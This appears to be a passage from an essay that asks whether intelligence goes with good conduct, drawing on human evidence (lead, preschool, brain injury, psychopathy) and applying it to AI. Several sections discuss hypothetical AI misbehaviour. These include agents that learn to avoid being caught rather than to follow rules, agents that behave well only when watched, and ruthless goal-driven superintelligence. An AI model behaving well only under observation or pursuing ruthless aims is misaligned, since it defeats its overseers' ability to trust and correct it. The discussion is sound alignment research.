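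Oddly, blood lead at age 11 had almost no correlation with the same children's IQ at 7 and 9, although lead should do most of its damage before then. The gap appeared only in adulthood, but elsewhere it appeared in childhood. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* pooled seven cohorts with 1,333 children, whose IQ at ages 5 to 10 was 6.9 points lower at a blood lead level of 30 µg/dL than at 2.4. More than half of that difference arose between 2.4 and 10 µg/dL.

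Conduct in Dunedin also varied with lead exposure. *Association of Childhood Lead Exposure With Adult Personality Traits* (Reuben, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) reports that parents and teachers described children with more lead exposure as more hyperactive and more prone to fighting, lying and stealing. Decades later, people who knew them well rated them as less conscientious and less agreeable. But lead exposure was only weakly related to criminal convictions, and the relation was weaker for violent offences than for others.

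These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the link between intelligence and conduct lead could produce. The correlation between lead and adult IQ was −0.11. A difference of 5 µg/dL, about one standard deviation, went with 0.11 standard deviations more antisocial behaviour at 11, which implies a correlation of about 0.11. If lead were the only thing connecting IQ with antisocial behaviour, their correlation would be the product:

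−0.11 × 0.11 = −0.012

That figure is tiny, but the true one is probably larger, because a single blood test at 11 is a poor measure of how much lead a child absorbed at two. It would be even larger in a city where exposure varied more. Even so, lead could account for much of the human pattern only together with many similar influences.

In *Association of Prenatal and Childhood Blood Lead Concentrations with Criminal Arrests*, Wright, Dietrich and colleagues followed 250 people from the same Cincinnati cohort that Cecil and colleagues scanned. Researchers had recruited their mothers during pregnancy and tested each child's blood for lead up to 23 times by age six and a half. County records showed 800 arrests after age 18, 108 of them for violent offences. After adjustment for sex, social status and the mother's IQ and education, each extra 5 µg/dL of blood lead at age six was associated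 with a 48 per cent higher rate of violent arrests, with a plausible range of 15 to 89 per cent.

Wright and colleagues had no data on fathers, which matters because Latvala and colleagues found that Swedish men with convictions tended to have lower-scoring sons, apparently for genetic reasons. Wright and colleagues also chose not to adjust for the child's own IQ. This was sensible for measuring the harm lead does, because if lead lowers IQ and low IQ leads to crime, adjusting for IQ would hide part of that harm. But it means we can't tell from the arrest figures whether lead affects conduct separately or only through intelligence.

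### The Swedish petrol reforms

Sweden's removal of lead from petrol came closer to an experiment. The legal limit fell by about 80 per cent between 1973 and 1981, and lead in the air fell most in the neighbourhoods where it had been highest. Grönqvist, Nilsson and Robling (2017), in *Early lead exposure and outcomes in adulthood*, used this change to study about 800,000 children. They estimated each neighbourhood's exposure from moss, which has no roots and takes its lead from the air, and compared children born in the same neighbourhood in different years. This removes the effect of any lasting feature of the neighbourhood, much as comparing brothers removes the effect of a shared home.

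The table gives the estimated effects of an extra 10 milligrams of lead per kilogram of moss in a child's first three years. Between 1975 and 1985, the average neighbourhood's level fell by 30 milligrams per kilogram.

| Outcome | Boys' average | Change for boys | Change for girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| School grades at 16 (percentile) | 44.9 | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Finished high school | 76.9% | −0.51 points | −0.11 points |
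| Any conviction before 25 | 24.4% | +0.29 points | +0.04 points |
| Conviction for property crime | 9.5% | +0.17 points | +0.01 points |
| Conviction for violent crime | 4.2% | +0.06 points | 0.00 points |

Only the first three changes for boys are statistically significant. At the estimated rate, the average fall of 30 milligrams would have reduced the share of boys with a conviction by about 0.9 percentage points. The effects also seem to have been concentrated among the more exposed children. Further reductions in lead made little difference to school completion once blood levels were below about 3.5 µg/dL, or to property crime once they were below about 5.7. In the more polluted neighbourhoods, boys' school results began to improve with those who were about one year old when the 1980 limit came in, which makes it more likely that lead was responsible.

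For men born before 1980, Grönqvist and colleagues also had the conscription test scores and psychologists' ratings that Elinder and Erixson used. Above a threshold, men with more early lead exposure had lower ratings for perseverance, emotional stability and social maturity, but their intelligence scores showed no consistent pattern. In the published version, *Understanding How Low Levels of Early Lead Exposure Affect Children's Life Trajectories* (2020), Grönqvist and colleagues conclude that traits like the ones the psychologists rated explain a sizeable share of the effect on crime and schooling. Grades fell while intelligence scores did not, which is a reason not to treat grades as a measure of intelligence.

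The result for intelligence is uncertain. *The Long-term Effects of Early Childhood Lead Exposure* (Nilsson, 2009) reported that less lead improved cognitive ability, but the three economists substantially revised that paper and merged it into the later one. Neighbourhood moss is also a rough measure of how much lead any one child swallowed. If the later result is right, though, lead contributed little to the link between intelligence and crime among Swedish men at those levels of exposure. It could contribute more at higher levels, where it probably harms both intelligence and conduct.

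### How much crime lead explains

Higney and colleagues pooled 542 estimates from 24 studies of lead and crime. They found strong signs of *publication bias*, meaning that studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find none. After correcting for it, they estimated that a 10 per cent fall in lead reduces crime by about 1.1 per cent. On that basis, lead explains a 10 per cent fall in American homicide since its peak. The homicide rate fell by more than half, so about four-fifths of the decline must have other causes. Some researchers have credited the removal of lead with a much larger share, as much as 90 per cent of the fall in violent crime.

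After adjustment for other factors, the average correlation between lead and crime was 0.16 across all the studies but only 0.01 in those that, like the Swedish one, used a policy or an accident to separate the effect of lead from that of family background. This suggests that much of the apparent effect in simpler studies comes from poverty and other disadvantages that accompany lead exposure.

Some of the stronger studies nevertheless report large effects. Anna Aizer and Janet Currie studied schoolchildren in Rhode Island and found that one extra µg/dL of lead in his blood made a boy 57 per cent more likely to spend time in juvenile detention, according to a summary by the Niskanen Center. Detention is rare, so even an increase of that size involves few boys. Lead probably causes some crime, but the evidence that the effect is large is much weaker.

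Research on learning has the same problem with publication bias. Crawfurd, Todd and colleagues corrected for it in *How Much Would Reducing Lead Exposure Improve Children's Learning* and still found that children with 2.7 times as much lead in their blood scored 0.12 standard deviations lower, though none of the underlying studies was an experiment.

### The Perry preschool

Between 1962 and 1967, the psychologist David Weikart and his colleagues in Ypsilanti, Michigan, recruited 123 Black children from poor families, most of them three years old and all with low IQ scores. They assigned 58 to a preschool programme and 65 to a control group, largely by the toss of a coin. The programme children attended classes every weekday morning, most of them for two years, and a teacher visited each family at home every week. The children planned their own activities, carried them out and discussed them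 with the group.

After the first year, the programme group's average IQ was about 12 points higher than the control group's. By age eight, the gap had shrunk to about one point. The difference in conduct lasted much longer. *Lifetime Effects* (Schweinhart et al., 2005) reports that by age 40, 36 per cent of the programme group had been arrested at least five times, compared with 55 per cent of the control group.

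James Heckman, Rodrigo Pinto and Peter Savelyev (2013), in *Understanding the Mechanisms through Which an Influential Early Childhood Program Boosted Adult Outcomes*, tried to find out which early changes produced the later ones. They used measures from middle childhood of three traits: cognitive skill, academic motivation and *externalizing behaviour*, which covers aggression, lying, stealing and disruption in class. They then divided the effect on each adult outcome as follows:

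effect on crime = sum over traits of (change in the trait × influence of the trait on crime) + unexplained remainder

A trait contributes only if the programme changed it and it also influences crime. Cognitive skill contributed little, since the programme had hardly changed it by then. The fall in externalizing behaviour accounted for a large part of the reduction in crime. Only preschool attendance was randomly assigned, so the estimates of each trait's effect on crime rest on ordinary correlations. The calculation also assumes that the programme did not change any unmeasured trait that is correlated with aggression.

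The sample was very small, with 58 people in one group and 65 in the other, so the gap of 19 percentage points in repeated arrests has a plausible range of roughly 2 to 36. The staff also didn't always follow the coin toss. They moved some children of working mothers into the control group because home visits were difficult to arrange, and they put younger siblings in the same group as older ones. In 2010, Heckman and other colleagues reanalysed the data with methods designed for small samples and for these departures from the coin toss, and they still found many of the effects. That makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the programme would work as well elsewhere.

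The temporary rise in IQ may also have mattered. Teachers may have responded better to children who started school with higher scores, with benefits that outlasted the higher scores. But the experiment makes it unlikely that better conduct in adulthood required higher intelligence in adulthood.

The Abecedarian Project in North Carolina seems to have had the opposite result from the Perry preschool. It gave poor children full-time educational care from infancy to the age of five, and their IQ was still about four points higher at 21. But Stevens Clarke and Frances Campbell (1998) found no significant reduction in arrests. Their study had only about a hundred participants, so it could easily have missed a modest reduction.

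### Is self-control the connecting trait?

Lead and the Perry preschool both seem to have affected children's self-control. Terrie Moffitt, Louise Arseneault and colleagues (2011), in *A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety*, studied self-control in the full Dunedin cohort of about 1,000 people. Observers, parents, teachers and the children rated it between the ages of 3 and 11. Among the fifth with the least self-control, 43 per cent had a criminal conviction by age 32, compared with 13 per cent of the fifth with the most. Self-control still predicted convictions after the researchers adjusted for IQ and social class.

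It correlated 0.44 with childhood IQ. The conviction rates imply a correlation of about −0.25 between self-control and having a conviction, so if self-control influenced both IQ and crime and nothing else connected them, their correlation would be:

0.44 × −0.25 = −0.11

This is about nine times what lead could produce in the same city. But it depends on self-control being a cause of test scores, and a correlation of 0.44 could arise in other ways. A restless child may give up on hard questions and score below their real ability, so self-control would affect the score but not the ability behind it. Self-control and ability may also overlap, since working memory and restraint both involve holding a rule in mind while ignoring a distraction. Teachers may also give bright children too much credit for good behaviour.

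Self-control appears to be at least partly separate from intelligence. Moffitt and colleagues found that it predicted convictions among people with the same IQ, and lead exposure in Sweden apparently affected perseverance without affecting test scores. The two traits are not fully separate, because lead exposure in Dunedin was associated with lower working memory as well as lower conscientiousness. If self-control overlaps with intelligence and also restrains people from crime, it would make intelligence look more beneficial than it is.

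### Training that improves one without the other

For artificial agents, these cases predict that ability and good conduct will improve together only when the same feature of training improves both. Removing muddled and abusive text from a model's training data might improve both, much as removing lead from petrol would for children with enough lead in their blood to harm their ability and conduct. Extra practice at mathematics might improve only ability, and rewards for honesty might improve only conduct. A developer could test this by changing only one part of the training and measuring the effect on each.

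Training an agent to persist with long tasks and check its work might resemble teaching a child self-control. The agent would become more capable and, if it already had decent aims, more dependable. But self-control helps people carry out whatever they have decided to do, including fraud, and the same training would make an agent with harmful aims better at pursuing them.

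## Brain injury, psychopathy and Williams syndrome: separating intelligence from social motives

Self-control does not explain where people's aims come from. One explanation for why smarter people tend to behave better is that nearly everyone inherits the same few social motives, such as distress at another person's pain and a wish to be liked, and intelligence only helps people act on them. A mind's *motivational architecture* is the set of inborn drives and reward signals that determine what it finds worth pursuing.

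If this explanation is right, good behaviour depends on the inherited motives people share, so the evidence has to come from people with reduced social motives but not reduced intelligence, or the reverse. These include people with an injury to the front of the brain, people with psychopathy, and people with a rare genetic condition called Williams syndrome.

### Why people wince at someone else's pain

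Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the book's online supplement, they guess at how humans came to feel empathy for one another.

Our ancestors lived in groups full of rivalry, so it helped to know who was a friend and who might soon turn on them. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor had a brain much like the ones they were trying to predict. Evolution therefore gave them a way of pretending to be someone else. The brain takes on the other person's knowledge and wishes, then works out what it would think in that position. This pretence also affects the pretender's own feelings. When somebody drops a rock on their toe, an onlooker's brain imagines the pain, and the onlooker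 feels some of it and winces. Soares and Yudkowsky suspect that evolution later used the same machinery to let people think about themselves. They admit that the real history is probably messier.

An AI could not take this shortcut, because it does not start out with a humanlike brain. It has no pain signals, so it has to learn what hurts people as a fact about beings unlike itself. It could learn this perfectly and still feel no distress when someone is hurt.

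Soares had argued earlier that minds under the same pressure to cooperate might not have become kind. Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances, but a reputation for honesty, or a mind that others could easily read, might have helped them do the same. Soares and Yudkowsky give the example of aliens who were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. Such aliens might have calculated exactly how closely they were related to each neighbour and made explicit bargains with the rest, without developing general goodwill.

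Human kindness also has many details that could have been different, such as how far people adopt a friend's aims as their own, how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating bother them. Soares expects that if these details were different in another mind, humans would not recognise the result as kindness. He also doubts that an AI's kindness would survive its reflection on itself. If the AI noticed that it felt kindness only toward people it could see, it might resolve the inconsistency by dropping the kindness instead of extending it to everyone.

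These arguments establish that a mind could cooperate without being kind. We can't infer from them how often that would happen, because humans are the only species whose moral history we know in any detail. Soares and Yudkowsky say they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders, which is their expectation rather than an estimate from data.

### Rewards for sympathy and approval

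Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make a hypothetical brain-like AI safe, has a more detailed proposal. He treats the brain as a reinforcement learner, a system that comes to repeat whatever earns it a reward. Food is rewarding to a hungry person, and pain is punishing. Byrnes thinks a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, add social rewards to these, though nobody has yet identified the cells. He describes four such rewards in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026).

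| Reward | What sets it off | What it makes people want |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | A friend feels good | Their friends to be happy and not to suffer |
| Approval | A friend feels good while thinking about them | Their friends to like them and give them credit |
| Schadenfreude | An enemy feels bad | Their enemies to suffer |
| Provocation | An enemy feels bad while thinking about them | To pick fights |

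Much of people's moral motivation comes from the approval reward. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes explains how this reward could turn a wish to please into something like a conscience. It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. A woman feels good when her friend is pleased with her and bad when he is annoyed with her, so she learns to want his good opinion. The reward then spreads to similar situations, including ones where he is absent and she only imagines what he would think. Eventually she takes pride in keeping a promise that nobody else knows about. Because the reward responds to her thoughts as well as her actions, it can also make her ashamed of a wish before she acts on it.

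Byrnes contrasts this with the usual way of rewarding a machine. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. Byrnes thinks the robot would learn to want her to notice it following the rules, rather than to want to follow them. Similarly, a lesson that lying is bad would turn into a lesson that getting caught is bad.

Sympathy without the approval reward could also go badly wrong. An agent that wanted only to make people feel good might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Byrnes thinks people rarely reason like this because they also care what others would think of their methods.

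On this account, intelligence helps people foresee what a friend will feel and find better ways of pleasing or helping him, but it does not make doing so rewarding. Inherited social motives are not all kind, as the last two rows of the table show, and intelligence would help someone act on a grudge as readily as on a friendship.

### An injury in adulthood

The patient known as EVR was a successful accountant. According to *Opening the "Black Box"*, a tumour grew on the underside of both his frontal lobes when he was 35, and surgeons removed it. The operation damaged his *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, which helps people weigh the value of their choices.

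His intelligence and memory were still above average. But *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, which retells his case, describes two divorces in two years, a series of unsuccessful jobs, and bankruptcy after a risky venture with a man with a doubtful reputation. He could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant.

Adults with such injuries usually still know how they ought to behave. They can often solve a social problem that a researcher describes to them, but go wrong when a similar problem comes up in their own lives. Greene and Haidt (2002) point out that patients like EVR are more likely to hurt themselves than other people, so EVR seems to have lost prudence at least as much as kindness.

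### The same region injured in infancy

Injury to the same part of the brain seems to do more moral damage when it happens early in life. In 1999, neurologists at the University of Iowa described two young adults who had been injured before they were 16 months old.

A vehicle ran over the first patient when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, but by age three she hardly responded to punishment. As a teenager she stole from shops and her family, lied constantly and attacked people. When she had a baby, she was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The second patient was three months old when surgeons removed a tumour from his right frontal lobe. As an adult he ran up large debts, committed petty thefts, threatened people and sometimes assaulted them. He often lied for no apparent reason and, like the first patient, showed no guilt.

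Their teachers and doctors did not consider either of them unintelligent, and both scored between the 25th and 75th percentile on each of six parts of a standard intelligence test. Upbringing doesn't seem to explain their behavior either. Both grew up in stable middle-class homes with parents who devoted a great deal of time to them, and their siblings behaved normally. This sibling comparison is similar to the one in the Swedish registers, except that here the difference between the siblings is a known injury.

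Unlike EVR, the two patients had never properly learned the rules. They judged moral dilemmas mainly by how to avoid punishment, as a child of about ten typically does. The same neurologists had seen more than 25 patients injured as adults, who generally did not steal or attack people.

A plausible explanation is that children learn from their social feelings. A child who feels bad when a parent is upset has a reason to remember what caused it. The neurologists suggested that the early injuries had disrupted the brain's handling of reward and punishment, so the patients never learned the usual lessons. EVR had learned them long before his operation and could still recall them. This fits Byrnes's account, in which thousands of small rewards for approval gradually build a conscience, although the neurologists did not test for such a reward.

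Later research on more patients is consistent with this. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* reports that people with early damage made more self-serving moral judgements. One thought it would be fine to lie on a résumé or to harm an annoying boss. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability*, a review, cites two studies in which earlier injuries led to milder intellectual problems but more severe problems with social and moral reasoning. A young brain can apparently compensate for much of the damage to its thinking, but is less able to replace whatever teaches a person to care about rules.

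### Did the patients lose a motive or a skill?

These patients also had difficulties that were not social, so we can't conclude that the injuries removed social motives and left intelligence alone. Phineas Gage, the American railway foreman who survived an iron bar through his skull in 1848, is the most famous case of this kind. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a 2023 review, quotes his doctor's remark that Gage would not have accepted $1,000 for a few pebbles from a river bed. EVR spent hours deliberating about restaurants, which has little to do with sympathy.

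The two patients with early injuries had a similar problem. In a card game, they kept choosing packs that offered large immediate wins but even larger losses later. People who cannot feel the threat of a future loss may steal because the risk of arrest doesn't deter them, whether or not they care about the victim. Ordinary IQ tests would not detect this problem, and they did not detect the patients' serious weakness in planning. On the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, both patients scored at the 1st percentile on most of their attempts.

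Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at fitting means to ends. In that sense these patients were not fully intelligent, so they are not examples of brilliant planners who lack a conscience. They do show that a normal IQ is not enough for decent behaviour.

A September 2026 experiment casts further doubt on the idea that such patients no longer want to share other people's feelings. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues tested 13 patients with damage in this region, 13 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 16 healthy people. On each of 40 rounds, participants chose between two decks of cards before seeing a photograph of a child refugee. One deck required them to concentrate on the child's feelings, and the other only to describe the child's appearance. In a second version, they chose between judging another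 person's reaction to a picture and judging their own.

| Group | Chose to share the child's feelings | Chose to judge the other person's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage | 47% | 33% |
| Damage elsewhere | 44% | 33% |
| No damage | 37% | 31% |

Scheffer and colleagues expected the patients with ventromedial damage to avoid empathy more than the others, but these patients did not. The groups were so small, though, that only a large difference would have been easy to detect. Choosing a deck of cards also takes much less effort than comforting a friend, and patients with this damage often do well in a laboratory but badly outside it.

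Other experiments suggest that something goes wrong after the choice to pay attention. Patients with ventromedial damage have trouble recognising fear and disgust in faces, and their bodies react less to pictures of people in pain. In one experiment, participants overheard someone describe a personal tragedy and then divided money with a partner. Healthy people gave more to a partner they believed was suffering, but the patients did not. The patients may be willing to attend to another person's feelings yet be less moved by them, which would be a failure of the kind of reward Byrnes describes. The results could also mean that they fail to recognise the feelings.

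### Clever psychopaths and ordinary ones

People with psychopathy can lack kindness without lacking intelligence, and they have no obvious brain injury. Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation and impulsiveness. Films tend to portray psychopaths as evil geniuses, and Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist who wrote the classic description in 1941, listed good intelligence among the typical features.

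Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell (2018), in the preprint *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems*, combined 105 correlations between psychopathy and intelligence from studies of 27,094 people. They also separately analyzed psychopathy's callous and manipulative traits, its impulsive and antisocial traits, and two related diagnoses.

| Trait or diagnosis | Correlation with intelligence |
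|---|---|
| Psychopathy as a whole | −.07 |
| Callous and manipulative traits | .005 |
| Impulsive and antisocial traits | −.09 |
| Antisocial personality disorder | −.13 |
| Conduct disorder | −.11 |

With a correlation of −.07, people who are one standard deviation more psychopathic than average score about one IQ point lower:

0.07 × 15 = 1.05

The average psychopath is therefore not unusually intelligent, and any shortfall compared with other people is too small to matter in daily life. The correlation between intelligence and the callous and manipulative traits is practically zero. An earlier analysis, *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (2013), also found correlations near zero between mental ability and psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism.

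More intelligent people are not noticeably less callous on average, just as Anglim and colleagues found that they are not more agreeable. Intelligence is, however, weakly associated with less impulsive and antisocial behaviour. We would expect this pattern if intelligence, or the self-control that tends to accompany it, helps people manage their conduct without changing how much they care about others.

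But the average may hide real differences. More intelligent women were less callous (a correlation of −.17), while more intelligent men were very slightly more callous (.05). Results for psychopathy as a whole also varied between studies far more than chance would explain. Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues combined several questionnaires that measure slightly different things, which may account for some of this variation.

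A correlation near zero shows only that callousness and intelligence vary more or less independently among people, not how intelligence affects the conduct of someone who is callous. In the multiplicative toy model, greater intelligence should leave the conduct of a person with no concern for others unchanged and make a person with a taste for harm more harmful. Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues mention two relevant studies. In one, more intelligent psychopaths committed more violence, and in the other, intelligence made no difference to their offending. Both results fit the model, but they differ from each other, and two studies are too few to settle the matter. Even someone with no sympathy might use intelligence to foresee a prison sentence and stay out of trouble, so a study that found fewer offences among more intelligent psychopaths would not show that they cared more.

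Research on psychopathic offenders also complicates Soares and Yudkowsky's account of sympathy. Scheffer and colleagues describe experiments in which these offenders responded to other people's feelings when researchers encouraged them to, but not spontaneously. They therefore seem able to imagine another person's pain. This suggests that a brain that models others on itself may not be kind unless it also has something that makes their feelings matter to it, such as Byrnes's sympathy reward.

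### Warmth with a low IQ

Williams syndrome is nearly the opposite of psychopathy. People with the syndrome, estimated at between one in 7,500 and one in 20,000, are missing about 25 genes from one copy of chromosome 7. Their average IQ is about 50 to 60, though some score in the normal range. Many are strikingly friendly. They start conversations with strangers, look intently at faces and respond quickly when somebody seems upset.

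The combination of intellectual disability and warmth in Williams syndrome would be very surprising if warmth toward others grew out of general intelligence. It is much less surprising if warmth comes mainly from social motives that the loss of genes leaves intact or even strengthens. Together with psychopathy, the syndrome suggests that either intelligence or warmth can be impaired without the other.

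But someone can be sociable without being good. A child who walks up to a stranger may be affectionate, or may lack the caution that holds other children back. Many people with Williams syndrome are anxious, make friends easily but have trouble keeping them, and are easy to exploit because they are trusting. They may also respond strongly to another person's distress without being able to work out its cause or what would help. We would expect this if people use intelligence to act on their social motives, because a strong wish to help is of limited use to someone who cannot tell what help is needed.

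The evidence has other weaknesses. The syndrome is rare, so most studies have only a few dozen participants, and many rely on parents' descriptions. The missing genes affect several parts of the brain, so the syndrome does not isolate a single circuit for kindness. Researchers also haven't followed people with the syndrome on the scale of the Swedish registers, so it is hard to say whether their warmth leads them to do more good than other people with the same abilities.

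### How much of kindness do people learn?

Nobody is born disapproving of slavery, so upbringing and culture must supply much of what people value. A group of AI researchers including Quintin Pope and Alex Turner goes further with *shard theory*. They argue that genes build a learner with fairly simple rewards, and that its values then develop from experience as many separate habits of choice, called shards. They think genes don't install a value such as "care about other people", because genes have no direct access to the concepts a brain will later form. On this view, the human learning process is the best place to look for the source of kindness, and developers might be able to copy that process without repeating the evolution that produced it.

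Advocates of this approach have used a calculation to argue that the target may not be far away. Suppose that only one person in a thousand is as reliably kind as we would want a powerful AI to be. The amount of selection needed to pick that person out of the crowd, measured in yes-or-no choices, is:

log₂(1,000) ≈ 10

For one person in a million, the figure is still only about 20. A learning process that produces ordinary people would therefore need only a small adjustment to produce very kind ones. But the calculation starts from ordinary people, who already have working social motives, so it doesn't show how much a machine without those motives would have to change.

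Soares and Yudkowsky accept that culture matters a great deal, but they draw the opposite lesson. They credit the end of slavery partly to the Christian belief that all people are equal before God, and think human morality might have developed quite differently without that belief. They also doubt that developers could produce a good AI by raising it like a child, because the effects of human culture depend on the kind of brain it acts on.

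The patients with early brain injuries grew up in the same homes as siblings who turned out well and heard the same moral lessons, but did not absorb them. Learning seems to produce decent people only when the brain's own rewards are working. But no one would learn from those rewards alone that slavery is wrong. So the human evidence supports a combination in which inborn motives make moral learning possible and culture provides much of its content. Byrnes, whose own theory has both elements, thinks shard theory does not adequately explain why most people are not ruthless.

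### Can there be intelligence without values?

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, rejects the sharp division between intelligence and motives. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, August 2026), he argues that the two evolved together because both helped organisms to survive. An animal's senses pick out food and danger from the start, rather than giving it a neutral picture of its surroundings and leaving it to decide afterwards what matters. A bitter taste, for example, is both a dislike and a prediction that the food may be poisonous.

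He adds that intelligence could not work in any other way. A mind with no sense of what was relevant would face an impossible number of options. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, the number of possible sequences is:

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

That is more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world offers far more options than a chessboard. Heylighen concludes that intelligent agents rely on values to ignore nearly everything, and that the orthogonality thesis therefore does not describe minds that could exist.

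When EVR chose a restaurant for an evening out, he would go over each one's seating plan and the details of its menu, apparently because he had no feeling for which of these things to ignore. His IQ was above average, but his ability to value options was damaged, and he could hardly make an ordinary decision. This is fairly good evidence that practical intelligence depends on values of some kind.

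These values need not be kind. A chess program avoids most of those 10⁸⁸ sequences by estimating which positions are likely to lead to a win, which requires no sympathy for the opponent. A hawk's vision is also full of values, and none of them favour the mice it hunts. Heylighen himself says natural selection promotes selfishness. He expects language models to behave decently because they learn human values from human writing and because developers train them to please their users, so his optimism depends on where their values come from.

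Heylighen's argument also challenges the pessimists. If AI systems did not evolve by competing for food and mates, they should lack the human appetite for power as well as human sympathy. This is a fair point about inborn drives, but an agent with no love of power might still seek money or computers as a means to something else. He replies that an agent could never calculate the best way to pursue such a goal in the real world. But it would not need to, just as a chess program can beat every human player without calculating the best possible game.

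### Machines with and without social motives

If people behave well because their intelligence serves inherited social motives, a machine without such motives should become more competent as it gets smarter, but not kinder. In *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, Soares and Yudkowsky imagine an AI whose only goal is to make tiny titanium cubes. As it became smarter, it would get better at making cubes, but it would not replace that goal with friendship or justice, because that would not produce more cubes. They expect real AIs to have a jumble of drives that may shift as the AI reflects on them, but they see no reason for the shift to resemble a person growing up.

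As such a machine became more competent, it would also come to understand people better. It would learn what they consider kind, and might act that way for as long as doing so was useful. In Myers and Everett's terms, its moral competence would increase without any change in its moral motivation.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that a powerful agent trained mainly to get results would be ruthless by default, because such training finds whatever actions earn the reward. Humans avoid this because they evolved social instincts, and programmers would have to build in something equivalent on purpose. He thinks today's language models are an exception because they learn mostly by imitating people, who are not ruthless. But he doubts that imitation can take AI far beyond human knowledge, and expects developers to turn to methods that produce more ruthless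 AI when imitation reaches its limit. Readers who expect imitation and training for results to keep working well together have less reason to share his conclusion.

A machine with working versions of the social motives might show the human pattern and use extra intelligence to find better ways of helping. Byrnes would try to give it the sympathy and approval rewards and leave out the two directed at enemies. Nobody yet knows how to code these rewards, and copying them might not be enough. People seem to recognise their own kind partly by faces, voices and touch, so a machine without a human upbringing could apply its sympathy too narrowly and ignore people, or too widely and work for the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes is also unsure whether the approval reward would restrain an agent so powerful that it had no chance of getting caught.

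Developers could test the explanation by training two sets of agents and then making both more capable. The first set would be rewarded for good behaviour that a supervisor observes, and the second would have an internal equivalent of the approval reward. If the explanation is right, the first set's behaviour should improve mainly when the agents expect someone to check it, while the second set's should also improve when they expect nobody to check. The test would become harder to run as the agents became more capable, because they would get better at guessing when someone was watching.

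## Primates and foxes: whether social skill and kindness evolved together

Nearly all humans inherit social motives, which may have evolved together with the skill of working out what others want, because both helped people who lived in groups. Ancestors who misjudged a rival probably left fewer children, and so did those nobody wanted as a partner.

Biologists can test this explanation by comparing species. If it is right, the primates with the most demanding social lives should have the largest brains and be the most willing to help one another.

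### Group size and the neocortex

*Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) reports that the human brain uses about 20 per cent of an adult's energy at rest and up to 66 per cent of a child's, so such a large brain is unlikely to have evolved without some benefit. The *social brain hypothesis* holds that large primate brains evolved mainly to handle life in complex groups. An animal in a big group has to keep track of who is related to whom, who supports whom in a fight, and how each member behaved last time.

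The psychologist Robin Dunbar tested this in 1992 with data on 38 genera of primates. He compared their average group size with their *neocortex ratio*, which is the size of the neocortex (the outer part of the brain, important for memory and learning) divided by the size of the rest of the brain. Genera with a higher ratio lived in larger groups, and the line he fitted was:

log₁₀(group size) = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀(neocortex ratio)

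Humans have a ratio of about 4.1, and the logarithm of 4.1 is 0.613. The predicted size of a human group is therefore:

0.093 + 3.389 × 0.613 = 2.17, and 10^2.17 ≈ 148

Dunbar (2021), in *Robin Dunbar Explains Why His ‘Number’ Still Counts*, recalls that the prediction seemed low, so he looked up hunter-gatherers and found that their communities had almost exactly 150 members. But no other primate has as high a ratio as humans, so the prediction assumes that the line continues beyond the animals he used to draw it.

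In 2017 the anthropologist Alex DeCasien and two colleagues at New York University repeated the comparison with more than 140 species and newer statistical methods. Their paper, *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, reports that fruit-eaters have larger brains than leaf-eaters, and that several measures of social life do not predict brain size once body size and ancestry are taken into account. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien suggests that finding and eating fruit takes more thought, because it is scattered, ripens at different times and often has a tough skin. She also suggests that fruit is a richer food, which helps provide the energy for a larger brain. But in the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017), she says that foraging, social structure and cognition probably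 evolved together, with diet the more important influence on brain size.

Later studies give social life a larger role. Grabowski and colleagues used a method that allows for the time a species takes to adapt to a new way of life. In 128 species, they found that leaf-eating was associated with smaller brains and complex social life with larger ones. Diet, mating system and group size together explained 31 per cent of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) pooled 44 analyses and found that the results depend on how researchers measure the brain. Social life is associated with the size of the neocortex and of the whole brain, while diet is associated with brain size relative to body size.

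Dunbar (2024), in *The social brain hypothesis*, considers the relation between neocortex size and group size extremely robust, and extends it to carnivores, bats, whales and birds. *Why big brains* supports this only in part. It finds some link between social life and brain size in primates, but a more consistent one with diet. In carnivores, it finds that ecology matters rather than social life. So social life probably helped to enlarge primate brains, but it was not the only cause and may not have been the main one.

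### Intelligence for outwitting others

Even if social life made primates cleverer, they may have used that cleverness against one another. The psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten once watched a young baboon come across an adult female who had just dug up a root. He looked around and screamed as if she had attacked him. His mother chased the female away, and he ate the root. Byrne and Whiten collected many such reports of *tactical deception*, in which an animal benefits from using ordinary behaviour in a way that misleads another. The reports led to a rival explanation of primate intelligence, the *Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis*, which emphasises the benefits of manipulation.

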